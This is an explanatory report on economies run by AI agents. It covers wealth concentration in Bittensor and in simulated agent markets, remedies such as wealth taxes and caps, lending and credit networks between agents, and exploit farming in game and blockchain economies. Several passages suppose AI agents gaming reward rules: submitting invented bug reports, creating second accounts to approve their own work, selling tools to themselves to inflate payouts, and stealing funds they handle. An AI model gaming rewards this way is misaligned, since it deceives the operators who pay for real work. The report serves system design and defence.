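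Returns in proportion to holdings don't increase inequality by themselves. If an agent has 700 of 1,000 credits and everyone earns 10%, it ends up with 770 of 1,100, which is still 70%. *Blockchain Monetary Policy, Strategic Participation, and the Dynamics of Decentralization* (2025) studies cryptocurrencies that give out rewards by a lottery weighted by stake, the tokens each participant has committed to the network. Each participant's expected share stays constant, so the lottery doesn't correct an initial imbalance. The paper also cites evidence that concentration in real networks comes mainly from participants joining and leaving, not from large stakes growing faster.

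Fixed running costs can concentrate credits even when every agent earns the same percentage return. Suppose one agent has 700 credits, another has 100, and both earn 1% a day and spend 3 credits a day on computing. The first gains 4 credits a day and the second loses 2. An internal currency could easily produce this pattern, because a poor agent needs computing time as much as a rich one does.

Bittensor is a network that pays for AI work in its own token, TAO. It consists of subnets, each a market for one kind of task. "Miners" do the tasks and "validators" score the results. Miners and validators each get 41% of the new tokens, and the subnet's owner gets the rest. A validator's scores count in proportion to its stake.

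In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed nearly two years of data on 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake and received 24% of the rewards. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80–0.95 | 0.50–0.80 |
| Performance and reward | about 0.50 | 0.10–0.30 |
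| Stake and performance | 0.45–0.65 | about 0 |

They conclude that the network rewards stake much more than quality. This is convincing for validators, since the rules factor stake into their rewards. For miners, high rewards could instead lead to large stakes, because the network pays miners according to their scores and a successful miner that kept its tokens would build up a large stake. The performance scores are also weak evidence of quality. A validator's score measures how closely it agrees with the stake-weighted median, so the largest validators help set the standard for their own scores.

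Some of the concentrated stake belonged to token holders who had assigned it to a validator. This doesn't make control any less concentrated, because they also gave the validator their voting power. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated on average. The data end just before a February 2025 upgrade that changed how the network values subnets. By March 2026 the network had 128 subnets, twice as many as in the study, and divided rewards the same way, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

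### Markets run by AI agents

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) built a labour market for 25 agents that used five language models and had five different skills. All of them started with the same balance. Each agent paid others to do its tasks and bid to do theirs. After 24 rounds, the Gini coefficient for wealth was 0.33, compared with 0.42 when each agent did its own tasks. Over time, completed jobs also became more evenly spread among the agents.

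Trade may have helped by letting agents hand tasks they were bad at to other agents. But Liu and colleagues compare the two arrangements as complete systems, so other differences may have contributed. The market also removed its poorest agent every six rounds and copied its richest, which can narrow the gap without making any of the original agents better off.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* follows a simulated town over a longer period. The town's agents started out unequal, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.67. The paper compares agents' wealth ranks at the start and end of each run using a rank correlation, where 1 means the order stayed the same and 0 means the final order was unrelated to the starting order.

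| Simulated weeks | Runs | Rank correlation | Agents that moved to a different fifth | Final Gini | Richest tenth's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 0.672 | 58% |
| 12 | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 0.654 | 54% |
| 26 | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 0.643 | 51% |

If the order had been random by the end, 80% of agents would have moved to a different fifth. The wealth rankings in the town changed so slowly that two weeks of data would have suggested they were fixed. The slow change isn't surprising, since the agents spent little and had months of savings. The 26-week figures come from a single run, but all four 12-week runs had more movement than any of the two-week runs.

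So most of the town's inequality came from its starting balances, and half a year of trading removed little of it. Replacing the language model with gpt-oss-20b raised the two-week Gini by 5.8%, but also raised the share of agents that moved to a different fifth of the wealth ranking by 62%. An operator should track both measures, because wealth can become more unequal even as agents change rank more often.

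A single powerful agent might also take over a market. *Economy of Minds* tested this in its financial research task by adding a generalist with every tool to a population of specialists with one tool each. The system copies agents that do well, and the generalist multiplied briefly around the 11th and 12th tasks. Its group then shrank back to a single agent, while the groups specialising in company filings and web search grew to between five and eight agents each. The paper attributes this to the specialists' prompts developing precise rules for their own tasks while the generalist's prompt filled up with broad instructions.

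This is encouraging, but all the agents used the same language model, so the generalist had more tools but was no more intelligent. Each agent's bid was also fixed, so the test doesn't show what would happen if a rich agent could use its balance to outbid the others.

### When a large balance is useful information

A large balance can show that an agent is good at its work, but only after enough trades. Suppose an agent slightly better than its rivals wins 51% of its trades, gaining or losing 1 credit each time. After 100 trades, skill has earned it 2 credits on average, while luck has typically moved its balance up or down by 10. After 10,000 trades, skill has earned it 200 credits on average, while luck has typically moved its balance by about 100.

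Tomašev and colleagues worry about this kind of accumulation because AI agents can negotiate far more often than people. They cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants get better deals for their users. But many trades also make it easier for an operator to identify the better agents.

Judging agents too soon can do damage. In another version of Diagon, the market removed three agents every three rounds, six times the normal rate. The quality of the work and the agents' wealth fell sharply. Liu and colleagues don't isolate the cause, but many of the removed agents may simply have been unlucky.

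Balances are also less informative when payments don't reflect the work delivered. In Diagon, buyers decided after delivery whether to pay the second half of the price, and they underpaid for 14% of adequate work. Agents with a record of paying in full tended to end up richer (a correlation of 0.44). Perhaps other agents preferred to work for them, but rich agents can also more easily afford to pay in full.

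Concentration becomes a problem when a balance helps an agent earn more without doing better work. In the earlier example, the operator sells 5,000 hours of computing time a day at 10 credits an hour. An agent with 60,000 credits could buy a whole day's supply and resell it to the others for more. Its profit would come from controlling access, so copying the agent would only spread that strategy. Bittensor's large validators have a different kind of power, because their holdings give them more say over who gets paid.

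Unlike a game company, the operator of AI agents can test whether an agent's wealth comes from ability. It can copy a rich agent, give the copy an average balance and no existing customers, and compare their earnings over the next few weeks. If the copy earns about as much, the original probably does good work. If it earns much less, much of the original's income probably comes from its balance or connections.

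The operator can also record what each agent has earned from verified results, separately from the balance the agent can spend. The operator can then use this earnings history to decide which agents to copy, and can reduce large balances without losing that history.

### What each remedy costs

Suppose four agents have 700, 150, 100 and 50 credits. The table shows what happens when the operator applies each rule once.

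| Rule | Balances afterward | Gini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700, 150, 100, 50 | 0.50 |
| 20% decay | 560, 120, 80, 40 | 0.50 |
| Equal grant of 50 credits | 750, 200, 150, 100 | 0.42 |
| 20% wealth tax, shared equally | 610, 170, 130, 90 | 0.40 |
| Cap of 400, with the rest cancelled | 400, 150, 100, 50 | 0.39 |
| Reset to the average | 250, 250, 250, 250 | 0 |

**Equal endowments.** Giving agents the same starting balance hardly affects their incentives, because they receive it before doing any work. In the random-exchange model, balances that start equal become unequal, but the town shows how long an unequal start can persist. An equal start is therefore worth having, even if the operator needs other rules later.

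**Decay.** A charge in proportion to balances leaves the Gini unchanged because everyone loses the same percentage. What matters is who gets the new credits that replace the old ones. In the previous section's example, every agent received 10 credits a day and paid 4% of its balance. An agent with *w* credits therefore gains

10 − 0.04*w* = 0.04 × (250 − *w*)

credits a day before trading. One with 1,000 credits loses 30, and one with 50 gains 8. Trading aside, the gap between any agent and the average halves every 17 days.

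If the operator instead pays out new credits only for results, decay makes balances reflect recent work. Under a 4% daily charge, an agent that earns 10 credits a day more than it spends ends up with about 250. An agent that earned a lot a year ago but nothing since has almost nothing left. This makes balances more informative but penalizes saving.

**Wealth taxes.** Equal payments combined with a 4% charge are mathematically the same as the wealth tax in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (2015), which takes a percentage of everyone's wealth and divides the proceeds equally. In the yard-sale example, a 1% tax after every bet would leave B with 40 credits after 100 bets instead of 13. If the two kept taking turns winning, B's balance would settle at about 37 instead of shrinking towards zero. *Bounding the approach to oligarchy in a variant of the yard-sale model* (2023) finds that redistribution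 also produces a stable spread of wealth in a modified yard-sale model.

The tax has to be higher if rich agents are also more likely to win each bet. If redistribution is weaker than this advantage, wealth starts to condense again. An operator can't easily know where this tipping point is, so it should watch whether the largest accounts' share of credits keeps growing and raise the tax if it does.

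The main drawback is that agents receive their share of the tax without working for it. If each agent paid 5 credits in rent and received 5 from a wealth tax, rent would no longer bankrupt useless agents. The operator could avoid this by sharing the proceeds only among agents that have recently completed verified work, but some new or unlucky agents would then get nothing.

Taxing payments instead of balances also helps the poorest. When Drăgulescu and Yakovenko taxed every transaction and divided the proceeds equally, fewer agents were left with almost no money. But this tax weakens the rewards for early steps in a long chain.

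**Caps.** In the random-exchange model with payments of 1 credit and an average balance of 2, capping balances at 4 lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.6 to 0.4. But at any time, a fifth of the agents are at the cap and have no reason to earn more. If some agents are more skilled than others, the agents at the cap will often be the ones the operator most wants to keep working.

Capping what a balance can do is less harmful than capping the balance itself. Lui and Sun propose ignoring any stake beyond what the 88th-percentile wallet holds. In their data, this increased the number of wallets needed to control a typical subnet. *FairWave* (2026), a design for another kind of blockchain, makes part of each validator's reward depend on the square root of its stake, up to a maximum. Under a square-root rule, an account with 100 times as many credits as another counts only 10 times as much. Both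 rules fail if a rich agent can divide its holdings among many accounts.

**Periodic resets.** Resetting every balance removes all inequality at once but has the worst effect on incentives. Suppose agents know that everyone will have 250 credits on Friday. On Thursday, an agent with 700 might as well spend everything, even on things it barely needs, and one with 50 gains nothing by saving what it earns. A surprise reset avoids this the first time, but agents may then expect another.

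A reset also leaves the causes of inequality in place. On Christmas Eve 2008, thousands of Pardus players gave money to poorer players, which lowered the Gini from 0.67 to 0.65. Half the improvement disappeared within about 25 days. *Virtual social science* (2018), a review of the Pardus research, concludes that wealth depends on players' behaviour and their position in the network, so one-time redistribution doesn't last. The donations were small and voluntary, so the effects of a full reset might last longer.

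An operator that mainly worries about one agent cornering the computing time can limit how many hours each agent may buy per day, without redistributing any credits. An agent that reaches the limit can still keep its remaining credits or spend them on something else.

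## How agents lend, owe and default

An agent often has to pay for its inputs before it earns anything from the result. In the bug-fix example at the start, the coding agent spent 25 credits on computing time and testing, then collected a reward of 60. With a starting balance of 20 credits, it would have had to turn down the job and lose a profit of 35. A new or unlucky agent can be too short of credits to take a job, however good it is at the work. A loan lets it buy the inputs first and repay from the reward.

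An operator can let each agent's balance fall below zero, down to an overdraft limit. It can let agents lend each other credits they already have. Or it can let agents pay with IOUs. Each agent then sets a trust limit for every agent it knows, which is the most it will accept in that agent's IOUs.

| Arrangement | Who decides how much an agent can owe | Who bears the loss if it doesn't repay |
|---|---|---|
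| Operator overdraft | The operator | Everyone, through extra credits in circulation |
| Loan between agents | The lender | The lender |
| Trust limits | Each agent, for the agents it knows | Agents holding the borrower's IOUs |

Suppose an agent with no credits pays a supplier 40 from its overdraft, and the operator then deletes the agent. The supplier still has the 40 credits and nobody owes them any more, so the unpaid overdraft has added 40 credits to the total in circulation. If another agent had lent the 40 credits, its loss would have matched the supplier's gain and the total would not have changed.

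Overdrafts are the simplest form of credit, but raising every agent's limit by 10 credits adds as much spending power as giving every agent 10 credits. In the scrip model of Kash and colleagues, generous overdrafts could therefore make agents stop working, just as too many credits would.

### Paying through a chain of trust

In *Liquidity in Credit Networks*, Dandekar, Goel and colleagues (2010) studied credit networks, which need no common currency. Every agent issues its own IOUs, and two strangers can trade if a chain of trust connects them.

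Suppose a writer agent wants to buy documents for 4 credits from a searcher agent that doesn't know the writer. The searcher accepts up to 10 credits in IOUs from an analyst agent, and the analyst accepts up to 6 from the writer. The writer gives the analyst an IOU for 4 credits, the analyst gives the searcher an IOU for the same amount, and the searcher delivers the documents. Later, the searcher buys something from the writer for 3 credits.

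| | Searcher accepts from analyst | Analyst accepts from writer | Analyst accepts from searcher | Writer accepts from analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Writer pays searcher 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Searcher pays writer 3 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The searcher can pay the writer because every agent accepts its own IOUs back. Each payment uses capacity in one direction and creates the same amount in the other, so the totals on the two links stay at 10 and 6. If the writer had tried to spend another 4 right after its first purchase, the payment would have failed because the analyst would accept only 2 more.

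Dandekar and colleagues proved that when a payment can take several routes, the choice of route doesn't affect which later payments can go through, so software can use any route that works. Software would probably have to do the routing, since the agents in Imas and Krishnan's barter experiment never turned their IOUs into money.

The analyst takes an unpaid risk, because it still owes the searcher 4 if the writer disappears after the first purchase. It might reasonably charge a fee, but the proof about routes doesn't cover networks with fees.

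Trust limits give strong protection against false identities. Suppose the writer belongs to an attacker who creates 1,000 accounts that trust each other for a million credits each. To buy work from an honest agent, these accounts have to pay through a link where some honest agent accepts the attacker's IOUs. If the only such link is the analyst's, with its limit of 6 credits, the attacker can take at most 6 credits' worth of work, and only the analyst loses. If each new account instead started with a balance of 10 credits, the attacker would have 10,000 credits to spend.

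This protection depends on agents being careful with strangers. If 50 agents each let any newcomer owe them up to 5 credits, every false account could take up to 250. Copies of one language model may be especially vulnerable, because a message that persuades one copy to raise its credit limit could persuade them all.

Dandekar and colleagues also compared how often payments succeed with and without a central currency. For payments of 1 credit between randomly chosen agents, a central system fails at the rate

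(*n* − 1) / (*C* + *n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of agents and *C* is the total they can spend. If 100 agents have no credits but can each overdraw by 9, about 10% of payments fail. The table compares simulated networks, in which each link could carry 1 credit, with this formula for a central currency that gives agents the same total spending power.

| Average links per agent | Success in the credit network | Success with a central currency |
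|---|---|---|
| 10 | 75–78% | about 83% |
| 25 | over 90% | about 93% |

The network does almost as well when agents have many links, and adding agents with the same number of links makes no difference. A long chain with no alternative routes does much worse. If each link has a total capacity of 9 credits, a payment succeeds 90% of the time over one link but only 14% of the time over 19 links.

These figures assume that any two agents are equally likely to pay each other. In many workflows, writers always buy from analysts and analysts always buy from searchers, so IOUs would build up in one direction until they reached the trust limits. An operator could fix this by paying the final reward in credits and having agents use them to redeem their IOUs. Trust limits would then only need to cover the debts that build up between doing the work and getting paid.

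### When a borrower can disappear

A person who defaults can lose property, income or reputation, but an AI agent may have been deleted, or restarted from an earlier saved state with no memory of the loan. It may also have been copied, which makes it unclear which copy owes the money. The operator can handle restarts by recording the debt against an account in the ledger, so that the restarted agent still owes it, and can decide in advance how copies share a debt. Deletion is harder to handle because removing bankrupt agents helps the operator select good ones but leaves lenders with nobody to collect from.

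If a borrower defaults, the lender can keep the collateral even if the borrower is gone. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit GPU-hours or prepaid model use as collateral. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an agent's provider deposits a reserve before anyone uses the agent. If the agent breaks a promise, such as emailing only people on an approved list, users can claim compensation from the reserve.

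The agents that most need a loan have the least to deposit as collateral. Lightning, a payment network for cryptocurrency, has the same limitation. *Liquidity in Credit Networks with Constrained Agents* (2019) describes Lightning as a credit network in which locked funds replace trust. Locking funds removes the risk of default, but an agent must own them first.

The best collateral for an agent without savings is probably the reward for the job itself. If the operator locked the 60 credits for the bug fix in advance, a lender could lend the coding agent 25 credits and have first claim on the reward. The lender would still lose its 25 credits if the patch failed, but if the patch worked, the lender would be repaid even if the coding agent no longer existed when the reward arrived.

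Reputation can replace collateral only if an agent can't easily return under a new name, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent's choice between protecting its reputation and exploiting it for profit. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 credits of other agents' money each round and can either earn a 5% fee or steal 80%. Starting again under a new name costs 100 credits, so the agent would net 700 by stealing, compared with 50 by acting honestly. Stealing is more profitable unless the agent would lose more than 13 rounds of fees while rebuilding its reputation.

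A better reputation doesn't necessarily solve this, because it also brings the agent more money to steal. The operator could require a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. In this example, a deposit of 650 credits would make stealing no more profitable than a single round of honest work. But that is 65% of the money the agent handles, and honest agents would have to lock up just as much.

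*Unsecured Lending via Delegated Underwriting* (Estevez, 2026) proposes using sponsors instead. Suppose the operator lets agent A borrow up to 100 credits. A passes 30 of this capacity to B, and B passes 10 to C, so they can now borrow 70, 20 and 10. If C borrows 10 and vanishes, A and B can still borrow 70 and 20, but neither can recover the 10 that went to C, so total capacity falls to 90. An agent that creates extra accounts only divides its existing capacity among them.

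A borrower could still repay several small loans to earn a higher limit and then default on a large one. Estevez makes this unprofitable by never raising a limit by more than the interest the borrower has paid to cover expected defaults. If 10% of borrowers default, that interest has to be at least 11% of the loan for the lender to break even. At that rate, repaying 10 credits raises an agent's limit by at most 1.1, so honest newcomers' limits rise slowly too. The design hasn't been tested in practice. It assumes some agents are trustworthy to begin with, and it doesn't solve the problems of colluding sponsors or many borrowers defaulting at once. Simultaneous defaults are a serious gap if the borrowers are copies of one model.

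When agents belong to different companies, a lender might instead seek repayment from the borrower's owner. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal entity called an A-corp, which AI agents would run and identifiable people would own. It could hold property, take out loans and be sued, so a lender would have a claim on its assets even after the agents that borrowed the money had vanished. That claim would be worth little if the agents had already spent everything.

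According to *AI Identity* (2026), no jurisdiction has established a liability framework for autonomous agents. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that some agents may have no identifiable owner, and that owners may escape liability by arguing that they couldn't foresee what their agent would do.

Owner liability doesn't help when one operator owns both the lender and the borrower, because the operator would be claiming against itself. The operator can't recover computing time that a failed borrower has already used. It can only decide whose balance takes the loss, and that decision determines which agents have a reason to check borrowers carefully.

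### Ginko Financial and EBank

Lending becomes more fragile when one participant collects deposits from many others and promises to return them on demand. In Second Life, a virtual world run by Linden Lab, users trade in Linden dollars, which they can exchange for real ones. Ginko Financial, a bank there, attracted deposits with high interest rates. Users knew its operator only as Nicholas Portocarrero, the name of his character.

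In the summer of 2007, Linden Lab banned gambling, which removed about 5% of Second Life's economy, according to MIT Technology Review's *Financial Woes in Second Life* (2007). Benjamin Duranske, a lawyer who followed the case, told E-Commerce Times that people who had made money from gambling withdrew it all at once, some of it from a bank called Ginko. Ginko collapsed in August.

Duranske wrote in Virtually Blind's *Law Journal Says Ginko Financial Probable Ponzi* (2007) that he had become certain Ginko was paying earlier depositors with new depositors' money. Ginko converted every account into "perpetual bonds", which sold for pennies on the dollar. Depositors lost an estimated $750,000, according to The Week's *A virtual bank crisis*.

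From January 22, 2008, Linden Lab banned anyone from offering interest without a bank charter or government registration. Creative Shed's *Virtual banking* (2008) reproduces the announcement, which mentions banks promising 20%, 40% or even 60% a year. At 40%, a bank's debts double in about two years, so a bank without very profitable investments can keep paying only while new deposits grow. Linden Lab said it did not insure the banks and could not act as their regulator, The Escapist reported. The ban closed about a dozen banks and set off another run. An operator that controls the whole ledger could instead stop new deposits and have each bank repay its depositors gradually.

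At EBank, a player-run bank in EVE Online, the immediate cause was theft. In June 2009, its chief executive, known as Ricdic, took about 200 billion ISK. This was 8.6% of the bank's 2.3 trillion in deposits, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's largest player-run bank rocked by embezzlement* (2009). A board member said in Engadget's *New perspective on EVE Online's latest bank embezzlement* (2009) that Ricdic was also the lead teller and tracked all the collateral.

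Depositors then withdrew about 600 billion ISK, three times what Ricdic had stolen. Supporters deposited 105 billion, and the bank said its reserves were massive, according to Boing Boing (2009). The board replaced Ricdic and suspended new deposits. The game's developer banned him only because he had sold the ISK for about $5,000 in real money. The theft itself was within the rules, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Online game EVE sees virtual EBank robbed by CEO*.

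EBank survived the run, but Slashdot's *Virtual Bank Woes* reports that a few months later the bank turned out to have far less money than people had believed, and it froze its customers' accounts. Neither EBank's depositors nor Ginko's could check their bank's reserves. An operator can publish each bank's balance from the ledger, but a balance doesn't show what the bank owes. The ledger has to record loans and deposits as debts, or they look like ordinary payments.

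### Experiments with AI lenders and borrowers

There is little evidence on lending between AI agents. Agentverse, a working platform for agents, has a payment system but no lending or insurance, according to *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026). Estevez's sponsors exist only in theory, and there seem to be no experiments in which agents guarantee each other's debts.

The agents in Zhang and Shang's small worlds lent each other energy without being told to, but only 20 times in 24 worlds. Comparisons between matched worlds imply that 12 of those loans came from two of the worlds. Zhang and Shang counted a loan only if the borrower sent energy back within a day, so their data can't show how often borrowers defaulted.

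In *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026), groups of 15 small language-model agents traded a token that also served as collateral for loans. In each round, an agent could borrow money and buy the token, sell it and repay debt, or do nothing. When all the agents' menus listed borrowing first, the market ended with 58% more debt than when the menus listed repaying first.

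A borrowing limit of 70% of the collateral's value only partly offset this effect, because it restricted new loans but didn't require agents to repay old ones. No agent defaulted during the experiment, but Li calculated that a fall in the token's price would have caused about four times the losses in the markets that listed borrowing first. Llama agents bought 86% of the tokens purchased with borrowed money and Qwen agents never traded, so other models might respond differently. Still, the result is a good reason for operators to vary the order of options between agents, which is easy to do.

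Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, tested agents as lenders. In one game, 15 depositors decided over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank that could pay everyone if they waited. In another, eight lenders decided whether to demand repayment from a borrower whose investments hadn't yet paid out. Fu and colleagues ran each version 35 times, using seven models. They also let agents make binding promises to wait. Agents could do this in return for payment, under an unpaid agreement that the bank or borrower proposed, or by forming a coalition with other lenders.

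| | No promises | Paid promises | Unpaid agreement | Lenders' coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survived | 23% | 54% | 71% | 74% |
| Borrower repaid all its debts | 17% | 51% | 63% | 57% |

Paying agents to wait worked less well, partly because the promised payments added to the bank's or borrower's debts. Promises helped most when many agents made them early. Of the 29 borrowers that failed without promises, 26 failed before their first investments paid out.

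The design probably exaggerates how easily agents panic. Each agent gave a probability of withdrawing, and the software then used that probability to choose its action at random. A depositor that gave only a 5% chance in every round would still have a 46% chance of withdrawing at some point in the 12 rounds. Fu and colleagues also chose conditions in which failure was likely without coordination. Results varied by model too. Without promises, the bank survived all five runs with DeepSeek and none with four of the other models.

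Lenders that can demand their credits back at any time may race each other to do so. An operator can avoid much of this danger by giving loans a fixed term that ends after the borrower expects its reward, because lenders then can't demand repayment early.

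## How participants farm flaws in the rules that pay out credits

An agent can also end up with credits that it neither earned nor borrowed. Exploit farming means repeatedly using a flaw in the rules to collect credits without doing the intended work. Suppose an operator pays 10 credits for every accepted report of a software bug, and an agent invents bugs. This is profitable if

payout × chance of acceptance > cost per attempt

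If an accepted report pays 10 credits and reviewers accept 5% of invented ones, each invented report earns 0.5 credits on average. A person who needed an hour to write a convincing fake, and valued that hour at 3 credits, wouldn't bother. An agent that spends 0.1 credits on computing time gains 0.4 credits per report, and it can send in 1,000 a day.

An agent can also vary its reports, see which ones are accepted, and send more like them. If that raises the acceptance rate to 50%, the gain per report rises from 0.4 to 4.9 credits. The payout is still 10 credits, but attempts cost so little that even payouts too small to interest a person become worth farming.

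An agent can earn more by spending its credits on fake reports than on honest ones, even when each honest report pays more. Suppose an honest report costs 4 credits and reviewers accept 90% of honest reports, so each one gains the agent 5 credits on average. With the same 4 credits, the agent could send 40 fakes and gain 16.

Exploits differ in which part of the system fails, and so in what the operator has to repair.

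| Part that fails | How an AI agent might farm it |
|---|---|
| The ledger creates credits by mistake | Cancel an order and get back more than it paid |
| The payout follows a number that the agent can change | Sell a tool to itself at a huge price to raise the tool's official value |
| Accounts that look independent are not | Create a second agent to approve its own work |
| The auction depends on timing or on how bids are divided | Split one bid into several to get past a higher bidder |

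### Duplicated gold in Diablo III

Players of the fantasy game Diablo III could trade gold in auction houses run by its publisher, Blizzard. On 7 May 2013, an update raised the stack size for gold sales from 1 million to 10 million. Very large listings then exceeded the largest number the software could store. A player could list 6 billion gold and lose only 1.7 billion from their account, as IBTimes UK's *Glitch Nets Diablo III Players Trillions in Digital Gold* explains. Cancelling the listing returned the full 6 billion, so each cancellation created 4.3 billion gold. These amounts are consistent with a counter that resets to zero at 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

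Each attempt cost almost nothing and always worked, but a player needed billions of gold to start. Blizzard counted 415 players who used the bug, according to PureDiablo's *Blizzard's Official Statement on Diablo 3 Auction House Duping*. A forum post credited one of them with 371 trillion gold. At 4.3 billion gold each, that would have taken about 86,000 cancellations, so either the player listed much larger amounts or the figure is wrong.

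The bug was easy to notice because popular streamers demonstrated it to their audiences, according to Game Developer's *Diablo III economy broken by an integer overflow bug*. Schuster (2013) reported in *Diablo III gold dupe bug fixed with no rollback* that Blizzard stopped all gold trading the same day and had a patch ready within 30 minutes. Tracing the gold took much longer. Staff were still checking Tuesday's trades on Thursday afternoon and decided to keep the auction houses closed for at least another day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Diablo 3 Auction Houses Down At Least Another 24 Hours*.

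Blizzard banned the accounts involved or reset them individually. Resetting the whole game to its state before the update would have erased everyone else's progress too. By the time of its statement, Blizzard had recovered more than 85% of the extra gold.

Less obvious bugs can last for years. In EVE Online, a fault that began in 2005 let players' factories produce materials that should not have existed. The game's developer, CCP, published its findings in early 2009. Engadget's *CCP Games releases findings on EVE starbase exploit investigation* (2009) reports that more than 200 of these factories had produced goods worth an estimated 6.7 trillion ISK. Checking the money supply would probably have missed this, because the players were selling the goods for money that already existed. An operator should therefore check that it can account for stored results, reserved computing time and other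 assets, as well as credits. A rule that no refund can exceed the original payment would have blocked the first attempt to exploit the Diablo III bug.

### Prices that set their own rewards in EVE Online

Another scheme in EVE Online, in 2012, involved "loyalty points", which the new Inferno expansion awarded to players on opposing sides of a war for destroying each other's ships. Players could exchange the points for items and sell those for ISK. The ledger recorded everything correctly, but the number of points depended on the value of whatever was destroyed, and players could change that value.

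Five players first used a bug that awarded points for all of a destroyed ship's cargo, including the part that survived. They blew up their own freighters full of minerals and picked up what was left, as Engadget described. After CCP fixed that bug, they exploited the way the game priced items. The game valued each item at its average purchase price over recent days, so one or two expensive purchases were enough to raise the average for an item that hardly anyone bought. The players could then buy more of the item cheaply, destroy it using a second character on the other side, and repeat, according to CCP Games' *The FW Exploit 2012* (2012).

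The same could happen in a system that pays the owner of a tool 5% of its average price whenever another agent uses it. If the tool normally sells for 10 credits, each use earns the owner 0.5 credits. But the owner could sell the tool to its own second account for 10,000 credits, which costs it nothing because it controls both accounts. If nobody else trades the tool that week, each use then earns the owner 500 credits.

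The players farmed the scheme for about two weeks and then reported it themselves. They said they had made 5 trillion ISK, though CCP told Prima Games that it hadn't verified the total. AListDaily's *Eve Online Players Amass Fortune With Exploit, Report Themselves* put the gains at about $175,000. CCP's chart shows an enormous spike in loyalty points over those two weeks, so the company's data contained a clear warning.

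CCP corrected the prices of some items by hand, as it announced on 21 June in *Recent exploit discovered with Factional Warfare Loyalty Points* (CCP Navigator, 2012). It later changed the system to keep average prices closer to real ones. CCP took back the points and the items bought with them, but returned the ISK that the players had put in. The players kept their accounts, and the one who reported the scheme received the usual reward for informants, though CCP complained that they should have reported it before using it. An operator could also pay agents for reporting flaws, as long as the payment doesn't depend on how much they have already taken.

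Destroying your own property is unprofitable if the reward is always less than the property's value. A rule that keeps the reward below that value fails when the operator measures the value badly. Averaging over more sales, or refusing to pay rewards for items with few independent buyers, would make the measure harder to manipulate.

### Self-voting on Steemit

One participant can often create many accounts at almost no cost. These accounts, known as Sybil identities, can defeat any rule that counts accounts, such as one vote per agent. Steemit, a social network that began paying users in cryptocurrency in 2016, instead weighted each vote by the voter's tokens. *A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2019) points out that this weighting can remove the advantage of extra accounts, because a thousand tokens have the same influence in one account as they do split across a hundred.

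Token holders on Steemit could vote for their own posts. *Incentivized Blockchain-based Social Media Platforms* (2019) reconstructed the reward rules from Steemit's code. In August 2018, the network divided about 53,800 tokens a day among posts according to the votes they received within seven days. Authors got 75% of a post's reward and voters got 25%. If your vote added 100 tokens to a post's reward, you would get roughly 25 if someone else wrote the post and all 100 if you wrote it. A user could cast about ten full-strength votes a day, so ten worthless posts were enough to use them all.

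People who didn't want to write could sell their votes. The same study found 2.9 million payments, 16% of all transfers on the network, in which an author sent money with a link to a post and the recipient then voted for it. The busiest seller, probably a bot, made 113,068 such trades and earned nearly $1 million. Large holders rented out their tokens to give vote-selling bots more voting power, and one holder earned over $1.5 million this way.

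*EIP FAQ*, which explains a proposed fix, says that voting without regard to quality paid four times as much as honest voting, the same ratio as in the example above. It cites estimates that less than a quarter of active voting power was going to honest votes.

Anyone could see this on the public ledger, but changing the rules required the community's agreement. The fix came in August 2019, more than three years after the network started. Steemit raised the voters' share to 50%, according to its *Hardfork 21 is HAPPENING. What will change?* In the example, an honest vote would then earn 50 tokens instead of 25, but a vote for yourself would still earn 100.

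Two other changes were meant to address the remaining gap. Posts that would have earned less than 20 tokens now earned even less, so people would lose money by hiding self-votes across many small posts. The square-root rule for limiting rich accounts, by contrast, rewards splitting. Users also got a separate allowance of downvotes, which reduce a post's reward. Steemit's *Improving the Economics of Steem* explains that every downvote had previously used up voting power that could earn users tokens.

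*Impact of downvotes on bot and user engagement* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) compared behaviour before and after the change. Votes by bots and payments to bots fell significantly, but users lent bots as much voting power as before. People also voted, posted and commented less, and more of them downvoted each other in retaliation. Li and colleagues attribute these effects to the downvotes, but the same update also changed the reward split and the payouts for small posts, so comparing behaviour before and after it can't isolate the effect of the downvotes. None of the changes took back tokens that people had already earned by self-voting.

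### Copied evaluations in Bittensor

Bittensor's validators earn more when their scores for miners are close to the stake-weighted median. Because the scores were public, a validator could avoid the cost of evaluating miners by calculating the median from everyone else's scores and submitting that. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, this earned more per token than any honest validator received, because honest validators sometimes disagree with the median.

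To deter copying, Bittensor encrypts each validator's scores and reveals them later, so copiers have only old scores to work from. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) simulated this using historical data from 30 subnets, adding to each a copier that held 5% of the stake. On 20 subnets, a delay of 1.2 to 22.8 hours reduced the copier's return below the median validator's. On the other 10, no delay in the simulation was long enough to do this.

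A validator that copies others' scores can earn less than the median and still have no reason to stop, because its alternative is to assign its stake to an honest validator, which by default keeps 18% of the income. Copying remains worthwhile until it earns 18% less than the median, and delaying the release of scores didn't lower copiers' earnings that far on any subnet. Bittensor's documentation says that hiding scores makes copying impossible, but also that old scores remain good enough to copy if miners' rankings rarely change.

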